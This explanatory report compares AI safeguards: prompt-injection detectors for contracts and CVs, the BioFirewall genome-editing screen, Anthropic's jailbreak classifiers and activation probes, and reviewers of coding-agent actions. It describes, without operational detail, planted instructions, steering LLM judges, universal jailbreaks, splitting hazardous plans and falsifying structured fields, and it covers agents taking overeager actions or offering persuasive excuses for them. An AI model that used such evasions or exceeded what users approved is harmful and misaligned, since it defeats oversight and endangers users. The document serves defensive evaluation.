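Opus is accurate but expensive to run on every chunk of every contract. Haiku is cheaper, but it flagged the harmless request for the effective date in 80% of the contracts containing it. The team combined them in a cascade where Haiku reads everything and Opus reviews only what Haiku flags.

On Ivo's contracts, the cascade detected 90% of the planted instructions, the same as Haiku alone. It raised no false alarms on clean contracts or on the harmless request for the effective date. It cost 0.02 US cents more per contract than Haiku alone, while Opus alone cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade. Acting only on Haiku's most confident alarms would have saved the extra 0.02 cents, but it would have lowered detection to 84% and still flagged the harmless request 65% of the time.

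The cascade is less suited to the three claims that give no instruction. The guards detected none of them reliably. Haiku detected more of them than Opus did, so Opus probably overruled some correct alarms.

Heimann and colleagues wrote the prompt for the language models, and it defines an attack by its target and effect, much as their planted texts do. This gave the models an advantage over guards with no such definition. To test for overfitting to their texts, they had GPT-6 Astra Light write 48 new attacks and 48 harmless counterparts without access to the definition or the original texts. Most checks did about as well on the new attacks as on the originals, but PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 did much worse.

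### None of the attacks targeted the detector

All nine planted instructions were written to change the answer to a question about service levels, not to persuade a detector that the contract is clean. Some address any AI system reviewing the contract, which could include a language model used as the detector, and Haiku and Opus still flagged most of the instructions. This is only mild evidence that they resist steering, because an attacker who knew about the detector would have written different instructions. GPT-6 Astra Light's attacks weren't tailored to the detector either.

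The study therefore measures accuracy against untailored attacks (m and r in the break-even formula), but not how well the language models withstand tailored ones. Liu's tests have the same gap, so Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

Even so, the known figures count heavily against these particular patterns. If tailored attacks always defeated the cascade but never avoided the patterns, then at the cascade's 90% and the patterns' 22.2%, the patterns would catch more attacks only if over 75% of attacks were tailored. Assuming that tailored attacks never avoid the patterns is far too generous, given the NCSC's warning about denylists. If tailored attacks always defeat both checks, the patterns never catch more than the cascade.

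*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a test of CV screening, did include attackers who reword their instructions to get past a filter. It counted an attack as successful only if it changed the screening result, which the contract study did not measure. With text filtering, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded. Keeping the CV separate from the screening instructions stopped all of them, though only on an artificial set of CVs.

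A fixed rule can do better if it tests something other than wording. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched almost 200,000 real CVs for text that a human reader could not see. Fixed rules on size, colour and visibility picked out suspicious passages in about 2% of the CVs, and a language model then judged only those passages. An estimated 86% of the CVs flagged this way contained an attempt at manipulation. In a separate test on 100 manipulated CVs, Prompt Guard caught five. Over 90% of the hidden passages that Zhang and colleagues found contained material such as extra skills rather than instructions, so a guard that looks for instructions had little to detect.

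Like the file comparison that Lin recommends, these rules work regardless of how the hidden text is phrased. But they would not have caught any of the texts in the contract study, because those were all in plain view.

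## Screening plans for genome editing without reading the accompanying text

Much of what makes a genome-editing plan dangerous appears in structured fields, such as the size of the change, so a check can judge those fields and ignore the accompanying text. A contract check has to read the prose because any harmful term is there. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a screen that works largely by judging the fields. Injected instructions often got two language models to allow plans they had previously blocked, but did not change the screen's verdicts. However, the screen does not check whether the fields are accurate, so an attacker may target the step that fills them in.

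### Five kinds of hazard and three verdicts

Two safeguards already cover AI-assisted genome editing. The AI model may refuse a dangerous request, and the company that makes the DNA may compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. But the order doesn't show where in the genome the DNA will go, or whether a patient's children would inherit the change. BioFirewall examines the plan between those two points, for five kinds of hazard:

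- *Cargo*: whether the material the plan would insert has a harmful function.
- *Locus*: whether the place it would go is a risky one.
- *Edit type*: whether this kind of change is dangerous in itself.
- *Germline*: whether later generations would inherit the change.
- *Scale*: how large the change is, and how many edits it involves.

The screen then allows the plan, flags it for a person to review, or refuses it. Some findings lead to refusal on their own. Otherwise each hazard i receives a risk rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the screen combines them:

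severity = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r₅)

If the only two risks are 0.5 and 0.2, the severity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding findings can raise this figure but never lower it, as with the scores of the monotone malware classifiers.

Before assessing any hazard, the software copies the plan into a form with seven fields and drops everything else, including any notes to the reviewer. The only free text it keeps is the plan's stated intent, which is used in three of the five hazard checks. Because the screen does not ignore free text entirely, Ali and colleagues claim in their supplement only that the stated intent can add a hazard finding, for example by admitting a bad purpose, but cannot clear one by claiming a good purpose.

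### Injected instructions and the language-model judges

Ali and colleagues tested two open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, as an alternative. They gave the models descriptions of six hazardous plans and told them not to trust text inside a plan. Each model judged every plan unaltered, then with one of two injected instructions, and also with a respectable research purpose but no instruction. The table counts the cases in which a model refused or flagged the unaltered plan but allowed the altered one.

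| Judge | Research purpose only | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Six trials give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval runs from 17% to 83% for three flips in six, and from 50% to 100% for five. The results are good evidence that these two judges are easy to steer, but they can't show which judge is more resistant or which instruction works better. Also, six of Llama's eight flips started from a flag rather than a refusal.

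Claude Opus 4.8 withstood all 22 attacks in a different set. If those attacks were independent, this result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 13%. Nobody adapted the attacks to the model's answers, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the argument for a check that cannot be manipulated is much weaker if the alternative is a model like this one.

BioFirewall refused four hazardous plans, and none of 46 altered versions was allowed. Ali and colleagues say this result follows from the design. The test confirms that the code works as they intended, but it doesn't measure how well the screen would hold up against cleverer wording.

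### How well the screen detects hazards

The paper's most prominent detection rate is 72% (95% interval 43% to 89%), at a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. That rate is for a learned classifier of cargo hazard, which Ali and colleagues evaluated but did not build into the released BioFirewall screen. The released version instead uses a smaller model to compare cargo with a short list of hazardous and harmless references.

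The test used 844 sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for hazardous material and 362 were harmless. The interval for the classifier's detection rate is wide, partly because only four harmless sequences determine where the 1.1% threshold falls. At the same threshold, a simple comparison with known hazards caught 21% and a crude statistical shortcut caught 56%. The second figure is inside the classifier's interval, so it is unclear how much of the classifier's lead comes from recognizing the hazard itself.

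Three Claude models judged the same 844 sequences. Two often declined to give a verdict, more often when the sequence was hazardous. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is for hazardous sequences and the second is for harmless ones.

| Model | Declined to judge | Blocked, leaving out declined items | Blocked, counting declined items as blocks | Classifier's detection rate at the same false-positive rate as the previous column |
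|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0.3% | 0%, 0.3% | Not compared |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83%, 38% | 2.4%, 0% | 83.2%, 37.6% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76%, 7% | 28.1%, 1.5% | 83.0%, 8.0% | 98.8% |

A working screen must either pass or block the items its model declines to judge. If it passed them, Opus would catch 32 of the 482 hazardous sequences, or 7%. If it blocked them, Opus would catch 83% of the hazardous sequences and block 8% of the harmless ones. The classifier does better in both cases. The Opus comparison is more informative than the other one, which has a false-positive rate of 38%, because almost any good classifier would catch nearly everything at that rate.

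This compares a specialised learned model with three general ones from a single developer, so it provides little evidence about fixed rules. It also doesn't test whether the models can be steered, since the sequences contained no instructions. Results from hosted models can also change between versions. DeepSeek-v4-flash had a detection rate of zero in an earlier run and 78% in a later one, counting only the sequences it classified.

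There is less evidence on the released rules. The locus rules recognised 80% of one independent catalogue of risky sites. But among sites missing from the main list those rules are based on, a site linked to harm outranked another site only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ali and colleagues have no outcome data for the edit-type, germline and scale rules. Without an overall detection rate, nobody can calculate a break-even share for BioFirewall.

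BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but the plans are not independent. Ali and colleagues generated them from three templates, and 280 differ only in the name of one gene. The 95% upper bound on the rate of wrongly refused plans is 1.03% if all 288 plans are treated as independent, but 63.2% if the three templates are the independent units. These figures count only refusals, and a flag also delays a legitimate researcher. In a separate test, the screen flagged 6.8% of 605 genes with no known hazard.

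### Why the immunity does not depend on fixed rules

Withholding a plan's accompanying text from a screen makes the screen resistant to steering, whether its checks are learned or rule-based. It provides none of the other three properties that people look for in fixed rules. BioFirewall is deterministic and mostly rule-based, and Ali and colleagues present its immunity to steering as an advantage of deterministic screens over language-model judges. But the released cargo check is partly learned, and notes in the plan have no more effect on it than on the rules.

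In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) obtained the same immunity with two language models. The first model reads the untrusted text and can pass the second only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The second model chooses the system's actions and receives these values instead of the text. Each cell below gives the result without this restriction first and with it second.

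| Task | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

These models were carrying out tasks, but a model that checked tasks and returned a verdict would get the same protection. The loss in performance depends on how much of the useful information fits into the permitted values. A meeting time fits easily into a list of slots. But reducing a bug report to a category and some line numbers loses the explanation of what went wrong, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs without it.

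### Manipulating the step that fills in the fields

A person or program has to turn a request into a structured plan before BioFirewall can screen it. Ali and colleagues put this step outside their threat model and did not test it. If a language model writes the plan, an injected instruction might still get it to enter false values, even though the instruction can no longer influence the verdict directly.

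The effect on detection follows the earlier formula for attackers who switch to a route that a rule doesn't cover. If the screen catches a share r of hazardous plans when the fields are accurate, and attackers can falsify a decisive field in a share e of cases, the detection rate for tailored attacks is

r′ = r(1 − e)

The two open-weight judges reversed their verdicts in 16 of 24 trials with injected instructions. If the model filling in the fields were equally easy to manipulate, e would be two thirds, and a screen that catches 60% of accurately described hazards would catch 20%. Nobody has measured e for BioFirewall, and a model filling in a form may be harder or easier to manipulate than one giving a verdict.

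Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, found the same weakness while working through designs for several applications. In one, a separate model reduces each CV to entries such as years of experience, and a later step ranks the candidates. An instruction hidden in a CV can't reach the ranking step or harm other candidates, but it can still make the first model report too many years. In another, a model summarises a patient's symptoms and a doctor or database supplies the diagnosis. The model that explains the diagnosis receives neither the patient's message nor the summary, so the message can't change the explanation directly, but it can still falsify the symptoms used for the diagnosis.

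Even so, moving the manipulation to this step can help the defender, because a false entry is a specific claim that someone can check, as an employer can check a licence number against a register. The defender can also limit the effect of any one entry. In the shopping test, Jacob and colleagues turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10 and gave the deciding model the median of each score across the reviews. A dishonest review could still produce a false score, but one score among many barely changes the median.

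Attackers also gain less by lying if the system acts on the fields that the check reads. BioFirewall signs each verdict together with the plan it applies to, and its example integration places an order only with a valid approval for that exact plan. If the laboratory works from the same fields, an attacker who understates the size of an edit will get the smaller edit. An attacker can still lie about a field that the laboratory doesn't use without changing the edit. This protection depends on what happens after approval, which Ali and colleagues also leave outside their claims.

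Even when every field is accurate, an attacker can evade the screen by dividing a hazardous project among several plans. In 120 test attacks of this kind, each plan passed on its own. A monitor that considers all the plans in a session together caught all 120 attacks, but Ali and colleagues had built it to detect the two types of attack tested.

### When a check can do without the text

A check that ignores the accompanying text also loses any useful information that honest text would provide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit organisation whose recommendations BioFirewall sets out to implement. Its paper *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* recommends sending more context with biological designs, including their editing history and intended use. NTI argues that context helps people assess new designs that don't resemble any known danger.

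The two approaches are compatible if a check gives weight only to context that is hard to fake. Anyone can claim a good purpose, but a signed editing history or a verified identity takes more effort to forge. BioFirewall, for example, sends a flagged plan to review if the user is verified and puts it on hold otherwise, though no credentials can overturn a refusal. The release does not include the system that verifies users, so others must supply it.

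This design works only when the hazard can be identified from fields whose meaning no text can change. The size of an edit, the amount of a payment and the address of a recipient all qualify, as long as the system acts on those same values. A menu of purposes does not qualify, even though it contains no free text, because the applicant can select a false answer. Some checks can partly use this design, such as a code reviewer that sees an agent's commands but not its explanations or tool outputs. If the harm is in the wording itself, as in a contract clause or a chatbot's answer, a check that ignores the text cannot detect it.

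## Chatbot classifiers where no fixed rule can express the policy

Anthropic wants its Claude models to refuse to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but still answer ordinary science questions. It enforces this policy with learned classifiers, which people have spent thousands of hours trying to get past. The results suggest that training can make successful attacks rare and laborious. But outside experts completely defeated one version that had done well in its main test.

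### Why a keyword list falls short

The simplest fixed rule for this job is a keyword list, a kind of denylist. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the first version, gives the example of a policy that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Listing "mustard" would block cooks' questions, while listing only "mustard gas" would still block history students' questions and miss requests that described the substance in other words.

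Legitimate and dangerous work in biology can involve the same materials as well as the same words. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic compared its classifiers with language models given written instructions, not with keyword lists, so the case against lists rests on examples like these. A keyword list, like other phrase denylists, would probably stop few tailored attacks. If the classifier catches more untailored attacks, the list would rarely catch more overall. This is a good reason to prefer the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier is good enough.

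### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the first version from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. The permitted categories included explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The restricted ones included acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Training had four steps:

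1. A language model without safety training wrote questions covering all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The researchers had these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent.
3. A language model wrote new attacks based on descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers added harmless material from contractors and trained the classifiers to tell harmful content from harmless.

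The second and third steps are a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a check on attacks made to defeat it. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

Developers can change the policy by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. But the constitution only determines the training data, whereas a fixed rule would itself be the check. The classifier may therefore learn something different from what its developers wrote.

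The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt and was also trained on prompts that try to disguise the reply. After each token the model produced, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply, and no later text could restart it. The check was monotone in that narrow sense, but harmless-looking text early in a reply could still lower later estimates.

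Sharma and colleagues measured how much each classifier helped, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. About 14% of the prompts succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% when the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### What the 2025 tests found

The main results come from two different systems. People spent months attacking a prototype that was too strict to use. The best-known figure for the practical version comes from automated tests.

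Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) red-teaming the prototype, which means trying to break it under test conditions. None of the methods in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, and such a strict check should be hard to get past.

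The practical version covered only chemical weapons. With it, the system refused more than 95% of attacks of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% for a model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more computation.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a chatbot guarded by classifiers. It counted 339 serious participants, who spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The attack was easier than it would normally be, because participants had an automatic grader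 to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack, and because Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable answers at many stages to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a process would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The attacker must succeed at every step here, whereas one success was enough in the earlier calculation for repeated attempts. However, the 0.6% figure assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it works on all of them.

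These figures also don't separate steering from evasion, because the tests count only whether the attacker got the answer.

### Reading the whole exchange

The first version checked prompts and replies separately, so it could miss harm that is recognisable only when they are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply alongside its prompt. This improved detection but took 50% more compute, so they next put a classifier that needs less compute in front of a better one, as in the contract cascade. The final system also reads the chatbot's internal activations.

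The table compares these systems with Anthropic's reimplementation of the first version. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

| System | Serious flaws found | Universal jailbreaks in the main test | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
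|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious flaw took 30 hours to find. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, puts the extra computation at about 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.0.

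The savings are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. If the attempts were independent, one flaw in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the first version's rate of 0.019. The three later systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, which is somewhat better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

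Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, reported in 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% rate of the reimplemented first version. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Even if a classifier refuses only 0.05% of exchanges, most of those refusals can be mistakes, because harmful exchanges are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the classifier wrongly refuses about 50 harmless exchanges for each harmful one that arrives.

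### Reading the chatbot's internal activations

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The chatbot has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

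In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, which reads the text. The system then combines the two scores, before their conversion to probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh the probe's. But the classifier never runs on an exchange that the probe scores as harmless, so an attacker who gets past the probe gets past the whole system.

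Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's final output more easily than its internal representations. A plausible reason is that a chatbot has to process a disguised request correctly to give a useful answer, so its activations may reveal the real subject even if a separate classifier would miss it. A probe on those activations would then be testing for something close to a necessary condition for the harm.

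Still, the model computes its activations from text the attacker writes. The probe has learned which activation patterns usually accompany harmful content, but some harmful requests may not produce them. BioFirewall was immune because its check never saw the accompanying text, and a probe lacks that protection. A probe probably depends less on surface wording than a separate classifier does, but it can still be wrong for reasons nobody has found yet.

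The direct evidence for the probe comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testers. At a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary chats, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, those testers were not trying to defeat a probe. People attacked a probe only in the test of the complete system, which doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the probe.

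Other developers are interested in the same design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

### Blocking almost all of biology

A learned check can be as blunt as a keyword list if its developer sets it that way. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but considered the potential harm from misuse catastrophic. This is the case in the break-even calculation where allowing a dangerous request does more harm than blocking a legitimate one.

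Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the August update reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%. If the original classifier diverted nearly all biology requests, the updated one would still divert roughly one in seven. Those still diverted include professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

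Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, reports the same biology safeguards and a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, which blocks more requests that are probably harmless. False alarms also have a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

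Repairs can also cause more false alarms. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic considered the flaw minor because weaker models could do the same things without a bypass. By its account, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

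### Is a rare and costly failure good enough?

The case for relying on adversarial training is that an imperfect check is good enough if it makes attacks too much trouble. Anthropic's results give this some support. The serious flaws took skilled people many hours to find, and a company that finds one can retrain the classifier. Getting past a classifier can also make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on difficult science questions, using two attacks of kinds that had defeated the first version of the classifier. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But they worried about the difference between the two, which suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

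The opposing argument is that nobody knows what a learned check will miss until someone finds it. Testers in the main programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts. Experts working outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result was therefore a poor guide to what more capable attackers could do.

Fixed test sets are an even worse guide, because their attacks don't change in response to the check. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that attackers typically find new ways past defences that used to work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

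Both arguments can be right, since one is about how much effort an attack takes and the other is about whether it is possible. But the effort falls sharply once somebody publishes a working method. A universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find might take a second user only a few minutes to use. The classifier's protection then depends largely on how soon the developer learns of the method and how quickly it can retrain the classifier. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly lists the classifiers alongside bounties for reported flaws, searches for widely available universal jailbreaks and repairs to the ones found. It describes the remaining risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

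It can also be unclear whether a reported attack counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Such grades would make these disputes easier to settle, but Anthropic's tests would be more convincing if outsiders did the grading.

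Some failures have nothing to do with a classifier's judgement. During the prototype test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. A much larger gap became public in August 2026, when *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the classifiers had not covered the contractors' chats for 11 months. A fixed rule would not have helped either if it had been left off.

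A keyword list does not resolve this uncertainty. Refusing all questions about a subject such as biology would leave fewer gaps, but deciding which questions are about biology also takes a model, as Fable 5's launch showed.

A fixed rule can help more by controlling who has access. Anthropic notes that the same cybersecurity activity can be legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with what authorisation, and a prompt is poor evidence of either. Since 2025 Anthropic has exempted some users from the classifiers after manually checking their organisations and security practices. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the less restricted configuration of the same model. Users cannot get onto the list of approved organisations through anything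 they write in a chat, although an applicant might deceive the people vetting it. Anthropic still relies on the classifier for everyone else.

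## Reviewers that approve or block a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and uses online services for a programmer. It does harm through these actions, so a check can judge an action without reading everything the agent has read or written. A chatbot classifier has to read the conversation because the harm is in the words. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each released a model-based reviewer that approves or blocks a coding agent's next action in place of the programmer. Anthropic withholds most of the surrounding text from its reviewer, OpenAI supplies much of it, and Cursor lets its reviewer open files.

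### Approval fatigue

Coding agents used to ask the programmer before running most commands. Answering dozens of these prompts a day leads to approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do object when they are paying attention.

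Anthropic measured the problem by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor and giving them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode, Anthropic's reviewer, blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown.

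| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so 13.6% is probably too low for a programmer guarding a live database. Anthropic doesn't report auto mode's false alarm rate in these sessions. The 89% detection rate is for dangerous commands that nobody had written to get past the reviewer.

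Real sessions give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

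People who are tired of permission prompts write broad exceptions, so fatigue weakens fixed rules as well as human judgement. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python". An allowlist that would stop most harmful commands as designed may stop very few after users have edited it. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest exceptions while running.

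### What each reviewer reads

All three products use fixed rules to decide which actions need a review. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can access. Only requests to go beyond those limits reach the reviewer, which OpenAI calls Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

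Cursor's reviewer, also called Auto-review, checks actions that an allowlist and a sandbox have not already handled. Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and its auto mode reviews most other actions.

The reviewers differ more in what they read. A tool call is the agent's request to run a command or use a service, and a tool output is the result, such as the contents of a file or web page. The table draws on Anthropic's *Permission modes*, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and the companies' accounts of how they built the reviewers.

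| | Claude Code auto mode | OpenAI Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | The user's request |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | Not stated |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones | Not stated |
| Files | Only the project's standing instructions | Occasional read-only checks | Can open and search them |
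| Model doing the review | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as of April 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |

Cursor's reviewer opens files because a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the example of a command that runs a Python script, whose safety depends on what the script contains. Auto mode can judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because writing the file was a tool call, but it can't see a script that was already in the project.

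The drawback of Cursor's approach is that an attacker may have written the file the reviewer opens and put text in it addressed to the reviewer. Gomes and McPeak tested their reviewer on cases where the agent followed untrusted instructions, but they report no test of instructions aimed at the reviewer.

### Why Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations

Anthropic gives two reasons for removing text. The first is that an agent can produce persuasive excuses for a bad action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic wants the reviewer to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". This matters even when the agent isn't malicious. Auto mode is tuned mainly for honest mistakes and for overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user would approve. An overeager agent may be sincere when it explains why deleting something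 was necessary, which could make it more convincing.

The second reason is that hostile text usually enters through tool outputs. Suppose a web page contains instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow them. The reviewer can block the action without reading the page, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

The agent also writes the tool calls, which the reviewer has to read. But a computer carries out those calls, so misdescribing an action there would change what happens, whereas a false explanation leaves the action unchanged. Removing the explanation before the review firmly commits the reviewer to ignoring it, just as an employer commits to ignoring applicants' statements by never collecting them.

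Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a tool output or made it up. Sometimes the agent can supply the missing information in the command. For example, auto mode blocks a forced deletion of a folder when the command names the folder only through a variable whose value the reviewer can't find. The agent can try again with the exact path written out. The path is more reliable than the agent's explanation because it determines which folder the computer deletes.

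Withholding the agent's messages and the tool outputs makes the reviewer harder to steer, and can also make it more accurate in ordinary use. When Anthropic put that text back, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict.

Removing even more text worked less well. A reviewer that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages contain information the reviewer needs, and an outsider normally cannot write them. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and its published results for overeager actions rest on only 52 cases. The finding is therefore a good reason to test a reviewer with less text, but weak evidence that less text will usually help.

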